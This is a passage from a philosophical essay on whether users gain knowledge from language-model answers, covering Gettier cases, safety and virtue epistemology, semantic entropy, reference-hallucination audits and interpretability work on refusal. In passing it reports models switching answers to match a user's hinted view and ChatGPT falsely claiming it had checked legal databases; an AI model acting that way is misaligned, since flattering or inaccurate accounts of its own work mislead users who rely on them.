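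Romanchuk and Bondar also offer a theorem, which assumes that the software does not distinguish between the agent's statements and a tool's, accepts all tool results as observations, and lets generated statements affect the standing of other statements. An agent can then make a claim, ask a second model about it, and count the reply as evidence for the claim. They conclude that circular justification is inevitable in such software, however good the models are. But they show only that one generated statement can affect the standing of another. Two witnesses also give the same kind of evidence, and one can support the other if they saw the event separately. Similarly, the second model's reply is weak evidence if it repeats the first model's guess, but stronger if it is based on the patient's records.

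The comparison with Gettier is loose. A Gettier case needs a true belief with a real justification, whereas a laundered statement can be false, as when the agent reports "pneumonia" and the patient doesn't have it. The laundered statement also has little or no justification by Romanchuk and Bondar's standard, although the software labels it as well supported.

A Gettier case can arise when a person relies on the label. Suppose a doctor accepts "pneumonia" because she has found the system's recorded observations accurate in the past. If the second model guessed correctly, the doctor has a justified true belief but does not know the diagnosis. If the model worked it out correctly from the patient's symptoms, the pneumonia explains the answer, and the doctor may well know the diagnosis even though the software wrongly labeled it an observation.

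## The view that the answer could easily have been false

Bogardus and Perrin try to explain lucky answers without considering what could easily have happened, but other philosophers think this is what we should consider. On their view, the user does not know where Johnston was born because her belief could easily have been false. The model could just as well have named another city, and she would have believed that instead.

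In Pritchard's terms, her belief is true by veritic luck. A belief free of such luck is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false given how the person formed it. A safety requirement, like the requirement of a causal link, applies even to users who assume nothing about where an answer came from.

### Sosa, Williamson and Pritchard

Philosophers usually explain "easily" in terms of possible worlds, which are ways things might have been. A nearby world differs only slightly from the actual one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares the versions of safety proposed by Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard.

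Sosa's 1999 version is that if the person were to believe the claim, it would be true. Some lucky guesses meet this condition. Suppose a model correctly guesses a mountain's height and a user believes it. The mountain could not easily have had a different height, so her belief in that figure is true in every nearby world where she holds it. But the model could easily have given her a different figure, which would have been false.

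Williamson proposed in 2000 that someone who knows something "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". The similar case can involve a different claim. In the encyclopedia's example, Pat draws cards from a hat and believes every sentence she reads on them. She draws "oranges are fruits" and then a sentence that places America in Australia. Her belief about oranges is true, but she does not know it from the card, because she could easily have formed a false belief the same way. Williamson's version therefore excludes the guess about the mountain as knowledge. It can also exclude lucky answers to sums such as 17 × 6, even though the correct answer could not have been different.

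Pritchard's 2005 version, which *Knowledge Under Threat* (2012) quotes, requires the belief to be true in "nearly all, if not all" nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way. He later added that it must be true in all of the very closest worlds. Pritchard (2020), in *Anti-luck epistemology and pragmatic encroachment*, uses the example of a sniper to explain why closeness matters. Someone the bullet misses by inches is luckier than someone it misses by a few feet, and a wide enough miss involves no luck. Similarly, a true belief is luckier if a smaller change would have made it false.

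A belief can be safe even if the person does not form it in every nearby world. Someone who sees a car coming knows that it is coming, even if she might easily have been looking at a squirrel instead. So a model that often declines to answer can still give safe answers when it does answer. Safety differs from sensitivity, an older condition which requires that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false.

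### The lottery ticket

Someone buys a ticket in a national lottery, works out that it has a one in 14 million chance of winning, and correctly concludes that it will lose. Most philosophers deny that she knew this from the odds alone, but think she would know it if she read the result in a good newspaper. Yet newspapers surely misprint results more often than once in 14 million. So knowledge cannot just be a matter of how probable the belief is.

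Pritchard's explanation is that she could easily have been wrong about the ticket, because only a few balls would have had to fall differently. Newspapers check results carefully, so they would print a false one only if much more had gone wrong. He asks doubters to imagine that a friend tears up their ticket because it will almost certainly lose. They would be appalled, and would say the friend did not know it would lose.

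The lottery also forced Pritchard to make his condition stricter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the ticket loses in almost all nearby worlds, so a condition that allowed a few errors would imply that the ticket's owner knows it will lose.

The newspaper reader may not be any safer. A small printing fault could change a digit, which seems a smaller difference than seven balls landing in the right slots. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) argues that Pritchard's approach has no advantage here over measuring the strength of evidence by probability.

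Williamson has another reason to separate safety from low risk. If a person is safe from being shot by each potential shooter, she is safe from being shot. But a small risk from each shooter can add up to a large risk overall. Similarly, if each of a model's 20 answers has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. A user who knew each answer should be able to combine them and know the whole list, but the list probably contains an error. Williamson avoids this problem by requiring that there be no nearby world in which the user is wrong. He then has to treat some errors as distant even though they have some chance of happening.

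### Pritchard's case against trusting generative AI

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, applies safety directly to models. He first distinguishes the trust we place in people from the trust we place in objects, such as parachutes and cars. To deserve the first kind, an informant must at least present what they believe to be true. He thinks that today's models have no beliefs and so can deserve only the second kind.

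He argues that that kind of trust also requires safety. A parachute might open 99% of the time but have a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It would be statistically reliable, but nobody should trust it. This is why skydivers carry a spare. The main parachute rarely fails, but two parachutes could not easily both fail on the same jump.

Because knowledge also requires safety, a source can be right nearly all the time and still not give knowledge to someone who trusts it without checking. Pritchard thinks generative AI is such a source. He accepts that its answers are generally accurate, because models learn to imitate what experts would say. But models also make things up, and usually retract the invention as soon as the user objects. He concludes that accuracy was never essential to what counts as a good answer for the model. In his view, these inventions show "epistemic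 indifference", a term he takes from Johan Fredrikzon, whereas experts say false things out of confusion or dishonesty. A system indifferent to truth will easily produce false answers, often in surprising ways.

If Pritchard is right, a user who simply trusts a model does not know that Obama was born in Honolulu. Pritchard reaches much the same conclusion as Kallay and Gehrman, but his reason is that the answer could easily have been false, whether or not the facts helped to produce it.

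He allows that future systems might be safe if developers can solve these problems. He also accepts that people can already gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they combine its answers with independent support, and denies only that they can gain it by trusting the model alone.

### Does every answer come close to being false?

Pritchard's parachute nearly fails on every jump, but a 99% success rate could also come from a batch in which one parachute in a hundred has torn lines and the rest are excellent. Someone wearing an excellent one is in no danger from its design, though she may have been lucky to pick it. Models sometimes invent things, but that does not show whether their correct answers are like jumps with Pritchard's parachute or like jumps with the excellent ones.

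A model's indifference to truth does not settle whether its answer could easily have been false, either. Pritchard himself compares models to thermometers, which also have no concern for the truth, and a good thermometer gives safe readings. Safety depends on how much would have to change for the answer to be wrong. Hardly anything would have to change for "Portland", whereas for "Honolulu" the model would have to lose or fail to use information that appears in a great many texts.

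The fact that models retract false answers when users object doesn't help much either. Young's tests showed that models can switch answers because of a hint about what the user thinks. A retraction may therefore be a response to the objection and reveal little about how the model reached its first answer.

The effect of small changes to an image is better evidence for Pritchard. A model can describe one picture correctly and get another completely wrong, even though people cannot see any difference between them. At UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Nikolaj Pedersen argued from such errors that many true beliefs based on AI are unsafe. However, the standard examples are attacks, in which someone alters an image to fool the model. If nobody is tampering with the user's pictures, she could not easily have uploaded an altered image, even though it may differ from the original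 by only a few pixels.

Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, shows that we cannot require a model to keep its answer under every small change to its input. Suppose we trust a model to recognise a handwritten 2 only if, whenever it classifies an image as a 2, it also classifies every image within some fixed distance as a 2. Suppose also that we can turn any realistic image into any other through a series of realistic images, in steps smaller than that distance. We can then gradually turn a clear 2 into a 7. If the model classifies the first image as a 2, it must classify the next one as a 2, and so on until it classifies the 7 as a 2. The model can therefore meet the requirement only if it classifies every realistic image as a 2 or classifies none of them as a 2.

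Hornischer concludes that a fixed range is too strict and finds a probabilistic standard promising. The result also bears on safety. A tiny change will always alter the answer for some images near the border between a 2 and a 7, but this does not make the model's answer about a clear 2 fragile. Similarly, a model's guesses about obscure people do not by themselves make its answer about Obama fragile.

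Hornischer suggests that, for a language model, similar inputs might be prompts that mean the same thing. This is a fair way to test Pritchard's claim. If "Where was Obama born?" and "What is Obama's birthplace?" produced different cities, the user could easily have received a false answer by wording the question differently.

### Two models that are right 95% of the time

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that justification requires errors to be unlikely overall, whereas knowledge requires each individual judgment to be robust. Two models with the same accuracy can differ completely in how robust their individual judgments are.

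Suppose a steady model and a variable model each answer the same 100 questions. The steady model gives the same answer to a question on every run, and it is wrong on five of the questions. The variable model is right on 95% of runs of every question. A user asks one of the models a question and gets a true answer. Whether her belief is safe depends on the method she used to form it, which can be described in several ways.

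If her method is "trust this model", her belief is unsafe with either model. The variable model could easily have given her a wrong answer to the same question, and she could easily have asked the steady model one of the five questions it gets wrong. Either way, she is like Pat with the cards. Vandenburgh mentions people who say what they know 90% of the time and deliberately make things up the rest of the time, and says we ought not to trust them.

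But suppose that such a person makes things up only about his fishing trips. Someone who asks him about train times is in no danger of being told something made up, and her method is better described as trusting him on trains. Now suppose the steady model's five errors all fall among ten questions on local history. If the user trusts it on astronomy, her belief is safe, because the model makes no errors there. If she trusts it on local history, her belief is unsafe even when it is true, because half of the model's answers there are wrong. With the variable model, the subject makes no difference to whether her belief is safe.

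The reliability of real models varies a great deal by subject. *GhostCite* asked 13 models, mostly from 2025, for references in 40 fields of computer science. DeepSeek's model had the lowest overall rate of invented references, at 14.2%, but its rate was 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in a catch-all category for other topics. A user who relies on it only for computer vision is using a much more reliable method than the overall figure suggests.

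The narrowest method is "trust the model on this question". The steady model never gives a wrong answer to a question it has answered correctly, so all of its true answers are safe. The variable model's true answers are all unsafe, because a different random choice of words could have produced an error.

| Method | True answer from the steady model | True answer from the variable model |
|---|---|---|
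| Trust this model | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Trust it on local history | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Trust it on astronomy | Safe | Unsafe |
| Trust it on this question | Safe | Unsafe |

Pritchard's conclusion therefore holds for the variable model under any of these descriptions, but it holds for the steady model only if the user's method is described broadly enough to include that model's errors.

### Choosing the method

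Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem. If the method is described too broadly, hardly anyone will count as knowing anything from other people. "Believe what you read in print" leads to many false beliefs, but a reader can still learn the lottery result from a good newspaper. If the method is described too narrowly, almost any true answer that a model repeats will count as safe, including a lucky guess that it makes every time.

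Williamson favours narrow descriptions of methods, which can depend on facts the believer cannot detect. For example, an observer might look at two people's wedding rings and judge that each person is married. If one of them always wears the ring and the other often doesn't, Williamson counts the two judgments as made by different methods, although the observer does the same thing both times.

His reason comes from cases where conditions gradually get worse. Someone looks at a pencil on a desk and slowly walks backwards until it is only a blur. Close up, she knows it is a pencil, and from far away she can only guess, but she never notices when her eyesight stops being good enough. If looking from any distance were the same method, her errors at a distance would prevent her from knowing even when she was close. A user might likewise begin by asking where Obama was born, then ask about less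 and less famous people until she reaches Johnston. At some point the model starts guessing, and she may not be able to tell from its answers when that happens.

This approach naturally distinguishes between believing an answer that the model recalled and believing one that it made up. The user's belief in "Honolulu" is then safe and her belief in "Portland" is not, which matches what most people would say about the two cases. These can count as different methods even though the model produces both answers by predicting the next word, just as looking at the pencil from the two distances can count as different methods even though the same eyes are used. This is a reply to one objection Pritchard could raise. He cannot object that the user is unable to tell the difference, because he agrees with Williamson that people can be mistaken about which method they are using.

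However, Williamson accepts that whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows. If so, safety cannot be an independent test of whether people gain knowledge from models. Someone who thinks the user knows where Obama was born will regard Johnston as a different sort of case, while someone who doubts it will regard both as cases of trusting a chatbot. Pritchard intends his condition to avoid this circularity, so he needs some other reason for choosing the broad description.

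A narrow method may also leave out something that matters to the user. Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, distinguishes a belief that is safely true from a person who is safe from error, and argues that only the second matters to us when we inquire. On the narrowest description, 95 of the steady model's answers are safely true. But a user who doesn't know which five are wrong is not safe from error, because when she picks a question she has a 5% chance of getting a false answer, the same as with the variable model.

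The variable model may even serve her better, because asking it again can help, while asking the steady model again does not. If she asks the variable model three times and accepts the answer that appears at least twice, her chance of being misled falls from 5% to at most 0.7%, provided the runs are independent.

### Asking again and again

Repeated questions can expose a guess, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai three different birthdays. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed this idea in 2024 into a measure called semantic entropy. The software asks a model the same question several times and groups together the answers that mean the same, so that "Portland" and "She was born in Portland" count as one answer. If *p* is the share of runs in each group, the entropy is

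−Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over all the groups. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, an even split between two cities gives about 0.69, and ten different cities give about 2.3. Farquhar and colleagues found that high entropy was a useful sign of a wrong answer, but the measure cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently.

*GhostCite* applied a simpler measure to references. It asked each model for the same kind of list several times and calculated

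stability = 1 − (number of different titles)/(total number of references).

If 100 references contain only 42 different titles, the stability is 0.58. Across the 13 models, average stability for real references ranged from 0.19 for Microsoft's Phi-4 to about 0.58 for DeepSeek's model. For invented references, the averages ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. Real references recurred more than invented ones in every model, often by a large margin. GPT-5 averaged 0.51 for real references and 0.04 for invented ones.

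Part of the difference may come from the measure. The more references of one kind a model produces, the more chances it has to repeat itself, and DeepSeek's model produced far more real references than invented ones. But this cannot explain the result for Phi-4, which invented 87% of its references and still repeated those less often than the real ones.

No single level of stability separates real references from invented ones. Phi-4's real references recurred less often than DeepSeek's invented ones. The models were also producing open-ended lists, so a model that could recall hundreds of papers on a topic might name different ones each time. A reference that appears only once may therefore still be safe.

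Like the other audits, *GhostCite* relied on matching titles, so some of the recurring references could match real works by accident. In the field of digital libraries, where the models invented about 80% of their references on average, the real title they produced most often was "Digital Libraries". The models may have recalled a work with that name, but the title is also an obvious guess.

Asking again gives evidence about safety because it samples some of the nearby cases. If the variable model had given the user a wrong answer on one of her runs, she would have seen how easily it could mislead her. But a few runs may not reveal this, since a model that is wrong 5% of the time will still give ten correct answers in a row about 60% of the time.

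More runs would measure the frequency better, but they would differ only in the random choice of words. They would leave out cases in which she phrased the question differently or the model learned from slightly different texts. Suppose a model that has no information about Johnston assigns a probability of 31% to "Portland" and 30% to "Seattle", with the rest spread over other cities. If the software always picks the most likely word, the model will answer "Portland" every time and the semantic entropy will be zero. Yet a trivial change to the question might make it answer "Seattle".

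Williamson discusses a similar case, in which a ball is balanced on the tip of a cone in a deterministic world. Given the exact conditions, the ball is bound to stay up, but it is not safe from falling, because those conditions could easily have been slightly different. Removing the randomness from a model's answers likewise makes them repeatable without making them safe.

A model can also be consistent, and usually right, without using any relevant information. Vandenburgh notes that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever detects it will be right most of the time, even if its answers have nothing to do with who is ill. If it never detects the disease, it gives every patient the same answer on every run and is right 98% of the time. A healthy patient who believes the model is much like the owner of the lottery ticket, though the patient's odds of being right are much worse.

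### What counts as independent support

Pritchard's proviso allows a user to gain knowledge if she has support for the answer besides the model's output. The user in these examples has checked many earlier answers, but those checks only give her reason to trust the model in general and would not have stopped her from believing "Seattle".

Suppose instead that she remembers that Johnston came from Oregon, and would not have believed any answer outside the state. She would have rejected "Seattle", but her belief in "Portland" is still unsafe if the model could easily have picked another city in Oregon, such as Salem. The support has to exclude the particular errors that the model could easily have made, so recognising the authors of an invented article is not enough either.

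A library catalogue does this for references because it can be right when the model is wrong, but asking another model may not help. *GhostCite* asked each of 13 models to judge whether 100 references were valid, and half of them were. Even with search switched on, the models were right only 38% of the time on average, which is worse than tossing a coin. Newer models may do better, but two models that learned from the same texts can make the same mistake.

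The user may not have to check every answer. Pritchard thinks a user's belief can be safe if she is alert to invented information and ready to examine what she reads. This depends on whether she would have noticed an error. Many people have heard enough about Obama's childhood in Hawaii to be suspicious if a model said he was born in Denver, so they have some independent support for "Honolulu" even if they never look it up. Someone who had never heard of Obama would have none. Pritchard's argument implies that this person cannot learn where Obama was born by trusting a model, whereas on Williamson's narrow view of methods they can, provided the model recalled the answer.

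## The view that the success is not due to competence

Safety concerns how easily a belief could have been false, while virtue epistemologists ask why it is true. On their view, people know something when they get it right through a competence, such as good eyesight or sound reasoning. The model did not get Johnston's birthplace right through a competence, so the user does not know it even though she is right.

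### The archer

Sosa explains the idea with an archer in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007). A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Suppose a skilled archer aims well, but a gust blows the arrow off course and a second gust blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it would have missed without the second gust. The first gust corresponds to the bad luck in Zagzebski's recipe, and the second to the good luck.

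A belief is accurate if it is true, and adroit if the person forms it competently. It is apt if it is true because the person formed it competently. Sosa holds that apt belief is knowledge. In *Knowledge and credit*, Lackey (2008) compares this with the philosopher John Greco's view that when we say someone knows something, we credit them for getting it right. For Greco, a person deserves this credit when her reliable abilities are the most salient part of the explanation of why she has a true belief. Sosa requires instead that her success manifest her competence, roughly as a glass manifests its fragility when it breaks.

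Competence can explain why someone holds a belief without explaining why the belief is true. Sosa makes this point about Nogot, who seems to own a Ford. Smith's reasoning about Nogot explains why Smith believes that someone in the office owns a Ford, but the belief is true only because someone else there owns one.

Lucky answers from models show the same gap between skill and success. A model that invents a reference shows some skill, since the title is plausible, the journal exists and the format is right. This skill helps explain why the user believes that the article exists, but not why she is right. Similarly, a model that guesses a birthday will give a real date rather than 31 June, but the date is correct only by luck. When a model gets 17 × 6 right through two errors that cancel, the second error happens to correct the first, just as the second gust happens to bring the archer's arrow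 back on target.

An answer can be apt even when the reasoning given for it is unfaithful. For example, the model added 36 and 59 by a competent method but described a different one. Compiler advice with a wrong explanation, as in Chacón Sartori's experiments, may also be apt.

The case of Rossi, the researcher on customer loyalty, is less clear. A model that invents a title for her article is like an archer shooting in fog who knows roughly where the target is. Skill brings the arrow close, but luck makes it hit. Sosa could say that the model competently identified Rossi's subject but not her article.

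### The user, the model and the developers

The user also shows competence, because she checked many of the model's answers before she came to rely on it. But she relied on it in the same way for Obama and for Johnston, so her competence cannot explain the difference between the two cases. They differ because the model recalled only the answer about Obama.

Some of the credit for "Honolulu" also belongs to the people who wrote the texts it came from and to the developers who trained the model on them. The developers' skill also explains why the answer "Portland" is fluent and names a real city, but not why it names the right one. They could earn more credit by training the model to decline when it has no information. The user could then trust an answer partly because the model gave one.

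But if the model and the people who made it deserve most of the credit, the user may not deserve enough to count as knowing anything.

### Directions from a stranger

Lackey had already raised this problem for knowledge we get from other people in *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know* (2007). In Lackey's example, Morris arrives at the station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, who has lived in Chicago all her life, correctly tells him that it is two blocks east. Lackey thinks that Morris now knows where the tower is, although he did little more than choose an adult to ask, and his belief is true because the passer-by knows the city.

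If knowledge requires a lot of credit, Morris does not deserve enough, and neither do many people who learn everyday facts from others. If it requires so little that Morris qualifies, the people in Gettier cases qualify too. When a driver sees the one real barn among fakes, far more of her success is due to her own eyesight than Morris's is to his choice of passer-by. Sosa accepts that the driver knows she sees a barn, but he still has to exclude the other Gettier cases.

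Wayne Riggs, who also defends a credit theory, replies that Morris does not know the way, because believing a random stranger without reflection is terrible practice. Greco replies that Morris does deserve credit if he can tell reliable informants from unreliable ones. Lackey agrees that Morris needs some ability of this kind, such as being ready to ignore someone who is obviously drunk or who says the tower is in France. But that ability doesn't explain why he is right about the two blocks, since a sober liar would have convinced him just as easily. If he needed to be able to spot such liars, a student in her first history class could not learn dates from her teacher.

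The user has done more than Morris. Lackey allows that someone who researches a doctor's background before a consultation may deserve some credit for what they learn from the doctor, and the user's year of checking answers is similar. However, the user did not learn from her checks that the model had information about Obama and none about Johnston, so for any single answer she is not much better placed than Morris.

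### Sharing the credit

Greco and Sosa also argue that people can share credit. According to Greco, someone else's outstanding ability does not cancel our own credit, as long as our efforts are appropriately involved. Sosa compares the hearer to a quarterback whose touchdown pass depends on the rest of the team. The quarterback deserves only partial credit, which Sosa thinks is enough for knowledge.

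Lackey objects that people in Gettier cases can deserve partial credit too. In one of her examples, Isabella works for three days on a long mathematical proof. As a joke, her roommate secretly removes a negation sign one night and adds one the next. The two changes happen to cancel, so Isabella reaches a true conclusion. She does nearly all the work competently but does not know that the conclusion is true.

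A defender of shared credit could require that the abilities of everyone involved together explain why the belief is true, without help from luck. Morris and the passer-by would meet this condition. Isabella would not, because her conclusion depends on the second joke. The user would meet it with "Honolulu" but not with "Portland". The condition gives the expected result in each case, but it abandons Greco's idea that the knower's own abilities matter most. It also relies on a separate notion of luck, even though competence was supposed to explain luck.

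The reply has a further problem if models have no beliefs, because the members of a football team are people who want to win. Riggs holds that a true belief is not accidental when something like a desire for truth sufficiently guides how the person forms it. If a source also had to meet this condition, a model without desires could contribute nothing, and the credit would have to come from its developers and the people who wrote its training texts.

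Sosa's account is easier to extend because it treats competence as a kind of disposition, and things without beliefs have dispositions. *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard 2012) describes someone who uses a calculator to multiply 12 by 13 and gets the correct answer, 156. The calculator is broken and produces random answers, but the user is unaware of this. The user does not know the product, but would know it if the calculator worked, even though a working calculator has no beliefs either. A model could therefore contribute to an apt belief without believing anything, though we might reserve praise for the people who built it.

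### The helper behind the thermometer

Pritchard agrees that knowledge requires ability, but thinks it also requires safety. According to Carter's *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard defended an account based on safety alone in 2005 and added an ability condition from 2007.

His main reason is the case of Temp, who reads the temperature of a room from a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its readings fluctuate randomly, but whenever Temp looks at it, a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true, so they are safe, but he does not seem to know the temperature.

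A working thermometer's reading changes to match the room's temperature, but here the helper changes the temperature to match the reading. Pritchard calls this the wrong direction of fit. Safety requires only that belief and fact agree in nearby worlds, whichever one adjusts to the other, so a stricter version of safety would not rule out this case. Temp lacks knowledge because his success comes from the helper, not his own abilities.

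We can construct a similar case for invented references. Suppose a hidden helper reads each reference that a model invents, then writes and publishes the article it describes before the answer reaches the user. The user could not easily be wrong that the article exists, but the helper would not make the model any better at finding real articles.

The view that the fact must explain the answer also gives the right result for Temp, because the room's temperature does not explain the reading. Another of Pritchard's characters, Alvin, is a harder case for this view. He has a brain lesion that causes him to believe he has one. His belief is true and safe, and the lesion explains it. But the belief results from a malfunction, not an ability, so Pritchard denies that it is knowledge.

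Pritchard also argues that an ability condition cannot replace a safety condition. A theory based only on ability would need a stricter condition to exclude the driver who sees the real barn, but a weaker one to include someone like Morris. He therefore uses safety to exclude the driver and keeps the ability condition weak enough to include Morris. On his account, a person knows something when her safe true belief is the product of her relevant abilities and her success is to a significant degree to her credit.

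The user's ability to choose sources is the same for "Honolulu" and "Portland", so any difference in what she knows has to come from safety.

Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, objects that Pritchard's ability condition does not guarantee the right direction of fit. The Temp case suggests why, since Temp reads the dial correctly and has no reason to distrust the thermometer, much as Morris chooses a suitable adult to ask. If Morris's modest contribution is enough, Pritchard needs to explain why Temp's is not. He could say that the passer-by's knowledge connects Morris to the location of the tower, whereas nothing connects the thermometer to the temperature. On that answer, knowledge also depends on the competence of the source.

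### Names that a model recognises

A model that could distinguish what it can recall from what it can only guess would be a more competent source. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does part of this. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no definitive record of him. Certain features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) lead the model to decline, and they seem to be active by default. Features for familiar people and topics, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppress them. When the researchers artificially activated these familiarity features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. Ferrando and colleagues had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2, as Kazei (2026) notes in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*.

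The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the familiarity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when they were suppressed enough, the model declined to answer. If a model made up a title for a familiar author and the paper happened to exist, the answer would be true but not apt, because the model would have recognised only the author.

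Cheang and colleagues found a similar limit in LLaMA-3-8B. They measured how well various methods separated the model's correct answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The methods scored about 0.86 to 0.93 when the wrong answers hardly depended on the person's name, like "Portland" for Johnston, but only 0.48 to 0.69 when the wrong answers drew on a real association, like "Chicago" for Obama. Likewise, training taught the model to decline 82% of the questions that had produced answers like "Portland", but only 33% of those that had produced answers like "Chicago".

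Some errors of this kind may be unavoidable. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) shows that a model with limited memory for each fact cannot recognise a substantial share of the true facts without also accepting some plausible false ones. But even skilled archers sometimes miss, and an ability does not have to be perfect to make a success apt.

A signal of recall may be more useful for judging aptness than for judging truth. Since the model has no information about Johnston's birth, a correct guess of "Portland" should look the same inside the model as an incorrect one. A detector that flagged both would misclassify the correct guess as false, but it would correctly identify that the model did not recall the answer. The existing studies cannot confirm this, because they sort answers by whether they are true. Kazei accepts that some answers happen to be correct when a model lacks the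 fact, but counts only wrong answers as confabulations.

### Declining for other reasons

A model can also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to whether it has the information. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, 784 questions. It answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined the other 147. Kazei could predict whether the model would decline or answer wrongly 7.4 percentage points more accurately from its internal state just before its first word than from the wording and type of question. But all 147 questions it declined were about events after its training data ended. It never declined the obscure questions about earlier events, although it got two thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that signs of a recent date triggered the refusals, not the model's uncertainty.

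Declining to answer also turned out to be separate from recalling the answer. When Kazei altered the model's internal state to discourage refusals, most refusals became wrong answers, while the answers that had been correct stayed correct.

Using the Qwen model's internal state improved predictions of whether its answers would be correct by at most about 3 points, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the improvement was 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions. Kazei points out that the Llama 3 models' training included a stage that taught them to decline questions they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on the other models mention nothing similar. If this training produced the difference, some of the credit belongs to the developers.

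Such results do not always reveal a hidden ability. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, when models generate answers ordinarily, ten features of the visible text predict correctness at least as well as internal states do. Internal states may also reflect how hard a question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in the reasoning, internal states added little to the prediction of correctness in comparisons between different questions that accounted for difficulty. But they could still separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain.

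### Recognising an answer and producing it

A model may recognise a correct answer that it cannot produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on made-up facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm these facts before they could state them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed the same pattern with real share prices and basketball scores.

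A model at this stage could guess several titles for a reference and keep the one it recognised. The final answer would have begun as a guess, but it could be apt because the model used its ability to recognise real titles to select it. This ability has limits too. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but also continued to confirm the old one.

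A model may also contain information that plays no part in its answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined cases in which models of up to 14 billion parameters chose the wrong first token. In a substantial share of these cases, the correct token could be detected in the middle layers. Ruscio and Thompson call this decodability, not knowledge or belief. Similarly, finding "Portland" inside a model would not show that its answer was apt, because the answer might have come from something else, such as the city's size.

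Even when a model shows genuine signs of recall, it may be recalling something it made up. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that during later training, models can memorise false claims they produce themselves. One test included 39 multiple-choice questions that offered both the true answer and the model's earlier hallucination. During training, the number of questions on which the model chose the true answer fell from 27 to 15, while the number on which it chose the hallucination rose from 8 to 14.

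Suppose a model invents "Portland" during training, memorises it, and later gives it to the user. The model might show every internal sign of recall, but the answer would not come from information about Johnston. To find this out, researchers would have to trace how "Portland" got into the model as well as how the model produced it. In 2025, Anthropic reported that even for prompts of a few dozen words, it took a few hours of human effort to understand the mechanisms its tools revealed.

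## Views on which these are not Gettier cases

The accounts in the last four sections assume that the user has a justified true belief about Johnston's birthplace but does not know it. Some philosophers would deny that her belief is justified. Others would say that she does know where Johnston was born, though only by luck. If we ask about the model instead of the user, it is unclear whether the model has a belief to assess.

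### A warning the user has already heard

Many chatbot users have heard that chatbots make things up. Defeasibility theorists worry about facts that the user has not learned. But if she already knows that models invent answers, that fact is part of her evidence, and it may leave her belief in "Portland" unjustified. Her true belief would then be like a correct guess about a coin toss, and we wouldn't need a theory of Gettier cases to explain why it isn't knowledge.

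The best support for this view is Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* (2025). Pritchard's argument against trusting generative AI was about knowledge, whereas Magnus asks how anyone should decide whether to believe a chatbot at all. He discusses five ways people judge other sources and argues that none of them works for chatbots.

People often trust a source because it is an established authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be one, because it has a model of how people talk but not of what they talk about. For example, a language model trained on chess games and chess conversation might play well for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. People also trust writers who sound like experts, because most people who learn to talk like physicists also learn some physics. But a chatbot can sound like a physicist whether or not it gets the physics right.

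A reader can also check whether a claim is plausible. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, though neither Popper nor Lewis appears in the name. But this check catches only absurd answers, and "Portland" and "Seattle" are equally plausible. Comparing several sources adds little if they are all chatbots, and a reader who is going to consult a library anyway has little need for the chatbot. Asking the chatbot to verify its own answer can also fail. When a lawyer asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether the cases it had cited were real, it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no way of doing.

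The remaining method, which Magnus calls calibration, is to test a source on things one already knows and then trust it on the rest. This works for ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if a source stopped being reliable exactly where the reader's own knowledge ended. But ChatGPT could describe inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, quite well and still get the related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis badly wrong, since only a handful of papers use that name. Testing it even contributed to the error. When Magnus asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, ChatGPT said it had no information, but when the question came after others about inductive risk, it produced several paragraphs.

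### How much the user's checks support

The user relies on something like calibration, so this objection applies directly to her. However, she tested the model on questions whose answers she had to look up as well as on what she already knew, so her checks can extend beyond her own knowledge. Whether they cover Johnston depends on what she asked. She has good evidence that the model is right about obscure people if many of her questions were about them, but much weaker evidence if most were about people like Obama. Magnus also points out that developers may alter a chatbot between conversations, so some of her checks may have been on what was effectively a different model.

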